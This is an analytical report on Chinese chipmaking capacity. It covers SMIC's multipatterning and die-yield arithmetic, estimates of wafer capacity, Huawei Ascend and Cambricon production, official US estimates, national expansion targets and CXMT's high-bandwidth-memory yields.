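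SMIC therefore uses multipatterning, which has two basic methods. The simpler one is to print and etch every other line, then shift the pattern and print and etch the lines in between. The other is to print lines in a single exposure, coat the sides of each with a thin film, and then remove the original lines, leaving two narrower lines of film in place of each one. Repeating the coating and removal turns those two lines into four. Further exposures cut the long parallel lines into the separate pieces that a circuit needs.

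Every extra pass takes time on expensive machines. If 20 layers of a chip need three exposures each instead of one, the factory needs 60 exposures for those layers instead of 20, and the same lithography machines can handle only a third as many wafers. Each pass also requires more etching, cleaning and measuring, and the patterns have to line up to within a few nanometers.

The extra passes also create defects. If each of the 40 additional exposures in this example added 0.005 fatal defects per square centimeter, the combined 0.2 would alone spoil more than half of all dies the size of the Ascend 950's (illustrative figures and own arithmetic). SMIC can push DUV further, but Epoch AI expects this would lower throughput, raise costs and make production problems more likely.

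SMIC's N+3 process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, by Epoch AI's figures, while TSMC's N3P, the process for Nvidia's Rubin chips, fits 224 million. Huawei's 950 die, at 400 square millimeters, would take up about 200 square millimeters on N3P (own arithmetic). Huawei's roadmap gives a density of 155 million per square millimeter for its 2025 phone chip, which would make the gap smaller, but companies count transistor density in different ways. SMIC's next process, N+4, should increase density by about 20%. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep a roughly two-to-one density advantage through 2030.

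### Why large dies fail more often

The standard simple model of yield assumes that fatal defects fall at random across the wafer. The chance that a die has none is then:

*Y = exp(−A × D)*

Here A is the area of the die in square centimeters and D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimeter. Epoch AI illustrates the effect of size with Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone chip, which has an area of 137 square millimeters, and assumes a yield of 70%. That gives:

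*D = −ln(0.70) ÷ 1.37 ≈ 0.26*

At the same defect density, the yield would be 18% for a 910C die of 665 square millimeters and 35% for a 950 die of 400 square millimeters (own calculation).

The number of dies that fit on a round wafer of diameter d is approximately:

*N = πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)*

The second term accounts for incomplete dies at the wafer's edge. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 80 dies of the 910C's size or 143 of the 950's, which are 40% smaller. After defects, SMIC would get about 14 good 910C dies or 50 good 950 dies, more than three times as many (own arithmetic).

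The same effect increases the disadvantage of SMIC's low transistor density. If SMIC could shrink the 950 die to the size it would have on N3P, with no change in defect density, each wafer would yield about 180 good dies instead of 50 (own arithmetic). TSMC's two-to-one advantage in transistor density would thus give it an advantage of about 3.5 to one in working dies per wafer.

Epoch's 70% is an assumption, and few published yields come with a die size. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that SMIC's 7nm process had a yield of about 30%, according to VnEconomy. Bloomberg reported a yield of only 20% for Cambricon's main chips, the Siyuan 590 and 690, according to TechRadar's *This Chinese chip giant is boosting production*. The table converts each figure into good Ascend dies, using an assumed die size where necessary.

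| Yield | Die size | Defects per cm² (own arithmetic) | Good 910C dies per wafer (own arithmetic) | Good 950 dies per wafer (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, Epoch AI's example | 137 mm² phone chip | 0.26 | 14 | 50 |
| 20%, Cambricon | 665 mm², assumed | 0.24 | 16 | 54 |
| 30%, Morgan Stanley | 665 mm², assumed | 0.18 | 24 | 70 |
| 30%, Morgan Stanley | 137 mm², assumed | 0.88 | 0.2 | 4 |

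Three of the four rows are fairly close. The last is hard to believe, because SMIC could hardly make Ascend dies at all with that many defects. Morgan Stanley's figure was therefore probably for large AI dies. Cambricon's very low yield implies slightly fewer defects than Epoch AI's 70% for a phone chip, if Cambricon's dies are about as large as the 910C's.

For the same reason, comparisons with TSMC can mislead. Tom's Hardware compares Cambricon's 20% yield with a 60% yield for TSMC's 2 nm process. If the 60% were for a phone chip the size of the Kirin 9020, TSMC's process would have more defects per square centimeter than SMIC's (own arithmetic). The difference between the two yields may reflect die size as much as factory quality.

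The model is probably too pessimistic about large accelerators. Defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies undamaged than random scatter would. Designers also include spare processor cores, so a factory can often switch off a damaged core and sell the rest of the die. But the 950 uses the newer N+3, which may have more defects than N+2. Some good dies are also lost in packaging, where sources told CSIS that about a quarter of 910Cs failed. At that rate, 14 good 910C dies would make about five finished chips (own arithmetic).

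### How many advanced wafers SMIC can process

In 2025 Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC would have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and they called this conservative. But in February 2026 Nikkei's sources said China was producing fewer than 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and 5 nm, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). The sources also described plans for much larger factories.

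The investment bank UBS's estimate is closer to Nikkei's. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* reports that UBS estimates China can make only 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month on all processes at 28 nm and below, so SMIC's 7 nm-class share would have to be considerably smaller.

Part of the disagreement may arise because SMIC owns machines that are not yet part of a working production line. Zhao told investors that SMIC had bought some key equipment early and might not be able to use it that year, because it had not yet bought the supporting equipment. One missing type of tool can leave the rest of a line idle. An analyst who counts shipments of lithography or etching machines could therefore arrive at 45,000 wafers while the factories process 20,000. Zhao also said that SMIC would add around 40,000 wafers a month of total capacity in 2026, but Tom's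 Hardware doubts that much of this will be for advanced chips.

Multiplying these estimates by the good dies per wafer gives an upper limit on Ascend production. The next table assumes Epoch AI's example defect density, a packaging yield of 80%, and a full year in which SMIC's advanced lines make only Ascend dies.

| Advanced wafers per month | 910Cs per year (own arithmetic) | 950s per year (own arithmetic) |
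|---|---|---|
| 20,000 (Nikkei, upper bound, early 2026) | 1.4 million | 4.8 million |
| 45,000 (SemiAnalysis, end of 2025) | 3.1 million | 10.8 million |
| 60,000 (SemiAnalysis, 2026) | 4.1 million | 14.4 million |
| 80,000 (SemiAnalysis, 2027) | 5.5 million | 19.2 million |

Switching to the 950 looks much better per wafer than per chip. A 950 has less computing power than a 910C, but 20,000 wafers a month would produce 2.4 million H100-equivalents a year if used for 950s and only 1.1 million if used for 910Cs (own arithmetic). The advantage would disappear if N+3 had about 0.47 defects per square centimeter, nearly twice as many as in Epoch's example.

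The table also shows how much SemiAnalysis's forecast depends on yield. Patel and colleagues thought SMIC could supply dies for more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. At the 18% die yield that Epoch's example implies, even all 60,000 wafers a month would fall short. 3DTested, a technology site, restates the SemiAnalysis forecast as over 5 million chips from half of SMIC's output at a yield below 50%. Half of the 60,000 wafers a month would make 5 million 910Cs a year, after packaging losses, if die yield were about 43% (own arithmetic). That is more than double the yield in Epoch's example, but defect density would have to fall by only about half to reach it.

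Patel and colleagues also almost certainly use a wrong unit when they write that at most 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for "millions of Ascend die per month." That many wafers have room for only 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size, even if every die works (own arithmetic). Elsewhere in the article, they estimate that all of SMIC's advanced capacity could produce tens of millions of dies a year, and 3DTested reports that 20,000 wafers a month would yield several million chips "annually." 3DTested also attributes to SemiAnalysis a forecast of up to 1.2 million 910B dies for the fourth quarter of 2025, or 400,000 a month. Making that many from 20,000 wafers a month would require a yield of about 25% (own arithmetic).

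### Phones, Cambricon and the other designers

Not all of these wafers can go to Ascend chips. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that SMIC gave Ascends a fairly small share because phone processors made more business sense. They made more sense because a wafer of Kirin 9020s would produce about 320 good chips, while a wafer of 910C dies would produce fewer than six finished accelerators (own arithmetic).

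Huawei has shipped more than 100 million devices with Kirin chips since August 2023, according to Global Times' *Huawei’s Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced*. That averages roughly 2.7 million devices a month, which would take about 8,400 wafers a month if every device used a chip like the Kirin 9020 (own arithmetic). Some devices probably use smaller chips or chips made on older processes. But recent sales may be above the average, and the new Kirin 9050 may need more silicon. It uses LogicFolding, Huawei's method of stacking circuits in two layers, which saves space inside the phone but not wafer area. Epoch AI calculates that if each layer yields 70%, about half of the stacks will work.

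Cambricon also wants more wafers. It aimed to make about 500,000 AI chips in 2026, including 300,000 of the Siyuan 590 and 690, up from an expected 142,000 in 2025, according to Bloomberg figures reported by TechRadar. It made about 10% fewer chips in 2025 than expected (own arithmetic). TrendForce thought mass production of the 690 might slip to the second half of 2026.

A rough budget for 2026 combines these demands with Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's chip mix. It assumes the same defect density as before and an 80% packaging yield for the accelerators.

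| Use | Chips per year | Assumed die yield | Wafers per month (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin processors | 32 million | 70% | 8,400 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 18% | 6,300 |
| Ascend 950PR and 950DT | 1,070,000 | 35% | 4,400 |
| Siyuan 590 and 690 | 300,000 | 20% | 1,900 |
| Total | | | about 21,000 |

The total is slightly above Nikkei's figure, even though it leaves out Cambricon's other 200,000 chips and everything that SMIC makes for T-Head, Baidu and smaller designers. It also assumes that each Siyuan chip has one die of the 910C's size. If Nikkei is right, SMIC's advanced lines have been full, and it could make more for one customer only by making less for another. The rationing is harder to explain if SemiAnalysis is right, because the same chips would then take up less than half of those lines' capacity.

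Huawei's production plan also fits the lower capacity figure. Bloomberg's sources said Huawei planned on at most 1.6 million Ascend dies for 2026. At 14 good dies per wafer, making them all in that year would take about 9,500 wafers a month (own arithmetic). Phone processors bring the total to around 18,000. The match is only suggestive, because some of the dies were already in stock and Huawei may have based its plan on the amount of memory it expected to have.

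Huawei could free wafers for accelerators by making fewer phone processors. Patel and colleagues argued that this would not leave China short of phones, since Xiaomi and Oppo can still have their chips made at TSMC. The 950 makes the switch more attractive. One wafer can make about 320 phone processors or the dies for 20 finished 950s, so each 950 displaces about 16 phones. At the $37,000 that Huawei was quoting for a 950DT card in September 2026, the same wafers would bring in more revenue as accelerators than as phones unless each phone brought in over $2,300 (own arithmetic). The advantage in profit is smaller because the card price also has to cover expensive memory. Using half of the phone wafers for 950s would add about a million accelerators a year (own arithmetic), if Huawei had memory for them.

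### The US government's estimates

American officials have given estimates that differ by more than a factor of ten. On June 12, 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, testified at a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee hearing on his bureau's budget and "the AI arms race" (Nimitz Tech, 2025). He said that Huawei's capacity to produce Ascend chips in 2025 would be "at or below 200,000," according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. He added that China was investing huge amounts and catching up quickly. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) presented the figure as a response to lawmakers who worried that China was gaining ground.

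Rhodium Group, a research firm, supports Epoch AI's explanation that Kessler's estimate leaves out chips with dies from TSMC. If that is right, the estimate describes SMIC's contribution, which is what matters for the view that logic wafers set the limit.

Patel and colleagues rejected the estimate as far too low. They argued that a single-digit percentage of SMIC's advanced capacity could produce more than a million Ascend dies, and that small improvements in yield could add more. The claim is plausible if their capacity figure is right. With 9% of 60,000 wafers a month, SMIC would need a yield of 19% to make a million 910C dies in a year (own arithmetic).

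But they were describing what SMIC could do from early 2026, while Kessler was talking about 2025. To supply dies for 200,000 910Cs, SMIC would have needed about 2,900 wafers a month, allowing for packaging losses (own arithmetic). That is 6% of SemiAnalysis's estimate of capacity at the end of 2025, or 15% of Nikkei's. An allocation that small is believable for 2025, when Huawei could still use dies from TSMC and, by SemiAnalysis's own account, SMIC preferred to make phone chips. Kessler's number may be a fair estimate of what SMIC supplied, but it is little help in estimating what SMIC could supply if Beijing insisted.

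The next official estimate was much higher. In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that White House officials thought Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. The estimate contributed to the decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, according to the House Select Committee's letter. Tom's Hardware noted that Huawei itself reportedly planned to make 600,000.

If "a few" means 3 million, SMIC would need about 44,000 wafers a month at a die yield of 18%, or 18,000 at 43% (own arithmetic). It could do this only if it had the capacity SemiAnalysis estimates and used a large share of it for Ascends, or if it had much better yields and almost no other customers. China would also need a source of memory for 3 million 910Cs. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, doubted that China could produce the 910C at scale without TSMC.

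Kessler used his estimate to defend export controls to Congress, and the White House used its estimate to explain why it had relaxed them. Neither estimate came with published calculations, so they add little to the outside estimates.

### When logic becomes the limit

Whether SMIC limits Huawei depends on SMIC's yield and on Huawei's share of its wafers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.07 million 950s in 2026, which would require about 2.7 million good dies if 80% of packages work. The table shows the lowest die yield at which SMIC could supply that many.

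| Wafers per month for the 950 | Share of 20,000 | Share of 60,000 | Lowest sufficient die yield (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 13% | 4% | 62% |
| 5,000 | 25% | 8% | 31% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 17% | 16% |
| 20,000 | 100% | 33% | 8% |

At the 35% yield from Epoch's example, logic becomes the limit if fewer than about 4,400 wafers a month go to the 950. That is a modest share of SemiAnalysis's capacity figure but more than a fifth of Nikkei's. The five-month delay makes that number harder to reach in 2026, because SMIC had to start many of those wafers when N+3 was newer and its yields were probably lower.

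A shortage of dies would mainly reduce the number of 950PRs, because Huawei can put its dies into the 950DT first. Epoch AI expects 320,000 units of the 950DT, which would need only about 1,300 wafers a month (own arithmetic). SMIC could supply that many under any of the capacity estimates. For accelerators with HBM, then, memory remains the tighter limit in 2026 even if Nikkei is right about SMIC.

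By 2028, SMIC could become the limit even for chips with HBM. Epoch AI expects Huawei to have enough Chinese HBM that year for almost a million H100-equivalents, with about a third of the national supply going to other Chinese designers. If all of that memory went into chips that needed as much logic silicon as the 950, with the same yields, SMIC would have to provide about 12,000 wafers a month (own arithmetic). With the 8,400 for phones, the total would again exceed 20,000, so SMIC would have to expand, improve its yields or make fewer phone processors to avoid being the limit. If SMIC had SemiAnalysis's figure of 80,000 wafers a month, most of its capacity would be left for accelerators that use cheaper memory.

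Zhao expects shortages to develop in roughly this order. He described an industry view that capacity would be very tight from 2027 until the middle or second half of 2028. After that, he thought, the supply of memory for AI might match demand while computing chips remained scarce. Zhao sells foundry capacity, so he has an interest in customers expecting shortages. He was also talking about the industry in general rather than Huawei's memory.

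Huawei's planned chips will also need more silicon each. The company plans to double performance with the Ascend 960 and again with the 970 in 2028. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 960 on N+3, like the 950, and the 970 probably on N+4, with only 20% more transistors per square millimeter. Most of the improvement therefore has to come from larger dies or more of them. If Huawei gets no more performance from each transistor, a 970 will need about 3.3 times as much logic wafer area as a 950 (own arithmetic).

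## The view that state-backed expansion will lift both limits

Optimists about Chinese chipmaking mostly accept that memory and logic chips are scarce today. They expect both shortages to ease within a few years, because Chinese buyers want every accelerator the factories can make, the government and Huawei are paying for more factories, and several companies are working on each bottleneck. They add that outsiders have underestimated Chinese chipmakers before.

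Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology institute in Beijing, told the state-run Global Times that chip design, equipment, packaging, components and materials were scaling up together in 2026. He expects much bigger breakthroughs over the next three years, whether or not the United States tightens its export controls. Ma (2026) makes a similar case in *China's chip push gains momentum*, pointing to a new generation of memory from CXMT and the earlier launch of Huawei's Ascend 960DT.

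### Buyers and money

The evidence for strong demand is very good. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data center in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. That one site would need half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 (own arithmetic). DeepSeek wants the chips for running its models, and Chinese labs still train mostly on Nvidia chips. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said the company has no plans for large-scale exports because it cannot even satisfy buyers at home, according to the Vietnamese site Kiến Thức. A company that builds a new accelerator factory in China therefore runs little risk of lacking buyers.

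Money doesn't seem to be scarce either. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer two years after it had bought almost none. SiCarrier, the toolmaker that Huawei set up, had raised another $2.8 billion. SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A full year at that rate would bring in 37% more than its 2025 revenue of $9.3 billion (own arithmetic), although much of the growth comes from simpler chips.

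Some of the state's money goes to chips other than AI chips. State-owned investors in the city of Wuxi are paying $834 million for a 20% stake in a new factory of Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, according to *Wuxi Pours 6 Billion Yuan into Massive Huahong Chip Expansion* (2026). The factory should process about 55,000 wafers a month, but it will use specialty processes, so it will add little to the supply of AI chips.

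### New factories for logic and memory

Hua Hong is also trying to make advanced chips. In March 2026 its subsidiary Huali was preparing a 7 nm process at a Shanghai factory whose most advanced process had been 22 nm, according to Reuters' *China readies 7nm chip production in efforts to boost tech self-sufficiency*. Huawei collaborated on the process, SiCarrier and other Chinese toolmakers supported the research, and the accelerator designer Biren was using the line for prototypes. Huali planned to have capacity for a few thousand wafers a month by the end of the year.

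heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* expected this to be enough only for small-scale production. But a few thousand wafers go a long way in accelerators. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, 3,000 wafers a month would make about 720,000 chips like the Ascend 950 in a year (own arithmetic). Huali's new process will probably have many more defects at first, and its customers will need memory too.

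The factories linked to Huawei could add much more, but little about them is certain. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that a plant dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would start production by the end of that year, with two more to follow in 2026. The three plants together could exceed the capacity of SMIC's similar lines, according to The Standard's *China aims to triple AI chip output reducing Nvidias dependency FT says*. TrendForce's *China Reportedly to Triple AI Chip Output Next Year* (2025) notes that Huawei denied planning any factory of its own and that the plants' ownership was unclear. Patel and colleagues don't believe the denial and think SiCarrier's funding is going into factories staffed by Huawei employees.

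Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* names two of the companies involved. PengXinWei runs pilot lines where Huawei develops and tests chips. Such lines are useful for learning a process but make few chips for sale. Dongguan Guangmao, founded in late 2023 with support from Huawei and the city of Dongguan, aims to make chips more advanced than 10 nm.

Huawei is reportedly working with the government and the Shenzhen company SwaySure on a large DRAM factory (Li, 2026, *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence*). *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026) describes the factory as part of an alleged network of at least 11 that Huawei controls. Huawei denies this, and the claim rests on press reports and analysts' posts. Even if the factory goes ahead, SwaySure will have to make good DRAM dies before anyone can stack them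 into HBM.

### The national wafer targets

The best-known figure for China's plans comes from two people who told Nikkei that the country aimed to raise output of relatively advanced chips from fewer than 20,000 wafers to 100,000 within one to two years. One of them also described a goal of adding another 500,000 wafers of capacity by 2030.

The original article does not specify whether these are wafers per month or per year. Tom's Hardware and The Asia Business Daily's *China Seeks to Expand Advanced Chip Production Fivefold* call them monthly, and TrendForce repeats them without giving a period. They are almost certainly monthly. At about 320 good phone processors per wafer, 20,000 wafers a year would yield only 6.4 million processors, but Huawei has been selling roughly 32 million devices with Kirin chips a year (own arithmetic). Foundries also normally state capacity by the month.

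If the extra 500,000 wafers come on top of the 100,000, the goal for 2030 is 600,000 wafers a month. TSMC handles about 1.3 million a month on its old and new processes combined, according to heise online. China would have to build almost half as much capacity as TSMC has, all of it for advanced chips, in about four years. Only one source described this goal. In Nikkei's own article, an executive at a foreign company that supplies SMIC with equipment doubted even the smaller target, saying that Chinese chipmakers would find it hard to expand quickly under so many restrictions on tools.

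UBS heard of a target of 150,000 to 160,000 wafers a month of advanced capacity, probably including 28 nm and 22 nm processes, by the end of 2027, according to a client note that Tom's Hardware quotes. The note also gives 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month for 2025 and at least 50,000 to 60,000 for 2026. Tom's Hardware treats these numbers as total capacity, but UBS's wording, "combined capacity expansion," suggests that they may be the amounts added each year. If so, meeting the 2027 target would require another year or so of building at a similar pace, not a sudden tripling of capacity. The figures would also no longer support a low estimate of SMIC's current capacity.

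Meeting the 100,000-wafer target would remove the logic limit for years. At the same yields as before, those wafers could make 24 million Ascend 950s a year, or about 12 million H100-equivalents, if the lines made nothing else (own arithmetic). But China's expected HBM supply in 2028 would be enough for the accelerators from only about 12,000 logic wafers a month. The remaining capacity could make phone chips or accelerators with slower memory. To make many more accelerators with HBM, China would have to expand its memory production just as sharply.

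### What an optimistic memory ramp would produce by 2030

Epoch AI calculates that such an expansion could allow Huawei to produce about 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. The estimate assumes that China's memory makers can process 2 million DRAM wafers a month at the end of 2030 and that 30% of them go to HBM. That is 600,000 wafers a month for HBM, 18 times as many as at the end of 2026.

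Epoch also assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, which is due in 2029 and has no published specifications. Huawei says that each generation will roughly double the computing power of the last, so Epoch puts the 980 at eight times the speed of the 950, or 16 PFLOPS in the 4-bit format FP4. It also assumes the chip will have 384 gigabytes of HBM.

The table shows the calculation from wafers to computing power. The middle steps are a rough reconstruction, which assumes that HBM capacity grows in a straight line from about 110,000 wafers a month at the end of 2028, that Huawei still gets 65% of the HBM, and that each wafer provides as much usable memory as in Epoch's 2028 forecast. It also includes the five-month lag between wafer and finished chip.

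| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| HBM wafers per month, end of 2030 | 600,000 |
| HBM wafers behind the chips finished in 2030 (own arithmetic) | 4.5 million |
| Huawei's share, at 65% (own arithmetic) | 2.9 million |
| Usable memory, at about 500 gigabytes per wafer (own arithmetic) | 1.45 billion gigabytes |
| Ascend 980s, at 384 gigabytes each (own arithmetic) | 3.8 million |
| H100-equivalents, at about 4 per chip (own arithmetic) | 15 million |

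The result falls in the middle of Epoch's range. It is about 15 times Epoch's forecast for Huawei in 2028, but memory supply grows only about fivefold between the two years. The remaining factor of almost three arises because the hypothetical 980 has about 95 gigabytes of memory per H100-equivalent, while Epoch's figures for 2028 imply about 270 (own arithmetic). Epoch considers the 980's memory capacity especially uncertain and presents the calculation as one scenario.

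The wafer assumption is also extremely optimistic. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT's 257,000 wafers a month in 2026 to be just under 15% of global DRAM production, which implies a world total of 1.7 to 1.8 million (own arithmetic). In Epoch's scenario, China alone exceeds that total by the end of 2030. Even if CXMT triples its capacity from the end of 2026, as Epoch says analysts expect, it would reach only about 1.05 million. Other Chinese companies would have to supply almost as much again (own arithmetic), and most of them have barely started.

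Epoch also mentions an estimate of 1.4 million DRAM wafers a month for all of China at the end of 2030, sourced only to "some estimates." Reaching that total would still take about 350,000 wafers a month from companies other than CXMT (own arithmetic), but it is easier to believe than 2 million. The next table shows how much the result depends on the two assumptions, with everything else unchanged.

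| DRAM wafers per month, end of 2030 | With Epoch's assumed Ascend 980 (own arithmetic) | With as much memory per H100-equivalent as in 2028 (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 15 million H100-equivalents | 5.4 million |
| 1.4 million | 11 million | 4 million |

Huawei could build chips with so little memory for their speed, but it would then need far more logic wafers. If the 980 gets no more performance from each transistor than the 950, and SMIC's process becomes only 20% denser, making 15 million H100-equivalents would take about 105,000 logic wafers a month at Epoch's example defect density (own arithmetic). China would have to meet its 100,000-wafer target and give Huawei all of the output. Halving the defect density would cut the requirement to about 62,000, still more than three times Nikkei's estimate of current national output. Each 980 would also contain as much logic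 silicon as 13 of the 950's dies, so packaging yields might well be lower than they are now.

The high scenario therefore requires success in memory, logic and packaging at once. The lower right-hand figure of 4 million seems a better guide to a good outcome for China. Reaching it would still require HBM capacity to grow about thirteenfold in four years (own arithmetic), and would give Huawei about four times the computing power that Epoch expects from Chinese HBM in 2028.

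### How earlier forecasts and targets turned out

The optimists are right that pessimistic forecasts have often failed, including those about Huawei's return to high-end phones and CXMT's growth. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to reach 490,000 wafers a month in 2030. Nine months later, SemiAnalysis was forecasting 500,000 for 2028.

Shipments in the first half of 2026 are further evidence against SemiAnalysis's prediction that Ascend production would fall. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in those six months, up from 300,000 a year earlier, according to *Huawei xuất xưởng hơn 100 triệu chip Kirin*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh that gives no source for the numbers. If they are right, Huawei needed about 230,000 more in the second half to beat SemiAnalysis's total for 2025 (own arithmetic). Some of the growth depended on stockpiled foreign memory,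 though, so it is weaker evidence about what China can make alone.

By the same figures, growth appears to have slowed. IDC counted 812,000 cards for all of 2025, so Huawei would have shipped about 512,000 in the second half of that year. The 572,000 shipped in the first half of 2026 would be an increase of only 12% (own arithmetic). To reach the 1.5 million that Huawei reportedly expects for 2026, it would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half. That is possible, since full-scale shipments of the 950PR were due then.

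Market share is a poor measure of how fast production is growing, because Chinese companies' share can rise just because Nvidia is selling less. Robin Xing, Morgan Stanley's chief China economist, said his colleagues expected China to make half of its own GPUs by 2027 or 2028, according to *HUAWEI представя авангардна рамка за разработване на чипове*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 часа. But Báo Hà Tĩnh put Nvidia's share of unit sales in China at only 34% in the first half of 2026, so Chinese companies had probably passed half already.

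Targets for factories and total output are a better test, and so far they have done less well than Huawei's phones.

| Plan | Due | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Triple China's output of AI chips (Financial Times) | 2026 | Ascend shipments up about 90% in the first half |
| Open three plants for Huawei's AI chips (Financial Times) | One by end of 2025, two in 2026 | Openings unconfirmed |
| Double SMIC's 7 nm output (Financial Times) | 2026 | SMIC publishes no figure |
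| Start 7 nm production at Hua Hong (Reuters) | End of 2026 | Prototypes in March 2026 |
| Raise advanced output to 100,000 wafers a month (Nikkei Asia) | 2027 or early 2028 | Too early to judge |

The tripling target is hard to judge exactly. Other Chinese designers may have grown faster than Huawei, and DIGITIMES's forecast implies that Chinese shipments of high-end accelerators would reach about 2.4 times their 2025 level. Many Ascends sold in 2025 contained dies from TSMC, so if the target covered only chips made in China, factories could have tripled their output while Huawei's total shipments less than doubled.

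The three Huawei plants had not ended Chinese chip companies' dependence on SMIC by July 2026. If the first plant had begun volume production by the end of 2025, competition for SMIC's capacity should have eased somewhat in 2026. But in March Reuters still described SMIC as the only Chinese company able to make 7 nm chips, and in July Liang and Li counted 15 chip companies competing for its capacity. The plants may have opened with low yields, or their output may be secret.

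RCR Wireless' *China aims to triple AI chip output* (2025) also cites the Financial Times for SMIC's plan to double its 7 nm output. That plan may have run into the lack of supporting equipment that SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, described to investors. Money cannot fix this quickly if foreign companies are barred from selling the missing tools to China and Chinese toolmakers cannot yet match them.

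Huawei has kept to its schedule for product launches better than its schedule for production volume. It moved the 960DT launch forward to early 2027, but it can do that without any additional wafers. The Straits Times reported that at the same event, Huawei's rotating chairman, Wang Tao, did not say how the company would overcome its manufacturing bottlenecks.

### Shortages into 2028

Huawei's admission that it cannot meet demand, which Peddie calls candid, is consistent with the optimists' view, because output can grow quickly while demand grows even faster. The shortage also gives companies a reason to build more capacity. The Straits Times reports that Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, which should give it more money to spend on suppliers.

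Zhao's forecast of a capacity shortage from 2027 into 2028 is more of a problem for this view. SMIC, where Zhao is co-chief executive, is supposed to lead the national expansion. If it were on course to multiply its advanced capacity within the one to two years Nikkei's sources gave, Zhao would probably be less sure of such a long shortage. However, demand for AI chips could grow faster than capacity even if the expansion is very fast.

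His timing also fits how long it takes to build a factory. The Wuxi investors announced their funding for Hua Hong's new plant in September 2026, and production should start in December 2027. If an advanced logic or memory factory followed the same schedule, chips from its first wafers would be in finished accelerators around May 2028 (own arithmetic), and the factory would need longer to reach full capacity and good yields.

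## How fast CXMT can learn to make high-bandwidth memory

Good yields are hard to reach in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. In October 2026, two people familiar with CXMT's plans told Reuters that only 20% to 30% of its newest HBM was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader (The Standard, *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*). At 70%, CXMT would get about three times as much usable memory from the same wafers. Forecasters who expect a memory shortage through 2028 think CXMT's yields will rise slowly, while optimists think the company will surprise people again.

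### From DRAM wafer to memory stack

HBM starts as a wafer of DRAM, the working memory of computers. CXMT prints the memory cells on a process called G4, with features of about 16 nm, which is three generations behind the newest DRAM from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, according to Zakaria (2025), *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*. HBM dies are larger than the ordinary DRAM dies CXMT usually makes (Tom's Hardware, *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule*), so fewer fit on a wafer.

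The dies also need through-silicon vias (TSVs), which are tiny copper-filled holes that carry signals and power between layers. One machine etches thousands of these holes deep into the silicon, and others line and fill them. The factory then glues the wafer to a carrier and grinds down the back of the wafer until about 50 micrometers of silicon remain, which exposes the far ends of the copper columns. A saw or laser then cuts the wafer into dies thin enough to bend and crack easily.

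CXMT can join the dies in one of two ways. SK Hynix tacks each die onto the one below with a little heat, then heats the whole stack to melt all the solder joints at once, and fills the gaps with liquid epoxy. Samsung and Micron put a sheet of film between the dies and press the stack from above with a hot tool, which melts the film around the joints. CXMT chose SK Hynix's method for its HBM3, according to ZDNet Korea's *中 CXMT, 韓 HBM3 추격 나서...내년 'MR-MUF' 방식 양산*, but Wang and colleagues still considered the choice uncertain in June 2026.

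A base die sits at the bottom of the stack and passes signals between the memory and the processor. According to a Korean report reposted in the forum thread *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, SMIC was expected to make CXMT's base dies on a 28 nm process. If so, the base dies would not use any of the advanced wafers SMIC needs for Ascend chips. The last step is to test the finished stack for speed, heat and errors.

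TrendForce estimates that it takes more than two quarters to get from a new HBM wafer to the final product. Epoch AI's figure of five months from wafer to finished accelerator may therefore be too short, especially for a company new to HBM. The delay also slows learning, because engineers who change something on the wafer may wait months to find out whether the finished stacks improved.

### Why taller stacks lose more

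Suppose that each layer has the same chance *p* of surviving the grinding, cutting and bonding, and that one failure ruins the stack. The share of stacks with *n* layers that work is then:

*Y = pⁿ*

A small increase in the share of layers that survive makes a big difference to the share of stacks that work. If 95% of layers survive, 66% of eight-layer stacks will work but only 54% of twelve-layer stacks. If 99% survive, the figures are 92% and 89%.

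Manufacturers test dies before stacking them to keep bad ones out. Without this test, if 70% of dies worked, only about 6% of eight-die stacks would have no bad dies (own arithmetic). Stacking can still damage dies that pass the test. Wang and colleagues list cracked dies, warping, heat stress and bad bonds among the problems, and say that even the leading companies struggle with them in twelve-layer HBM4.

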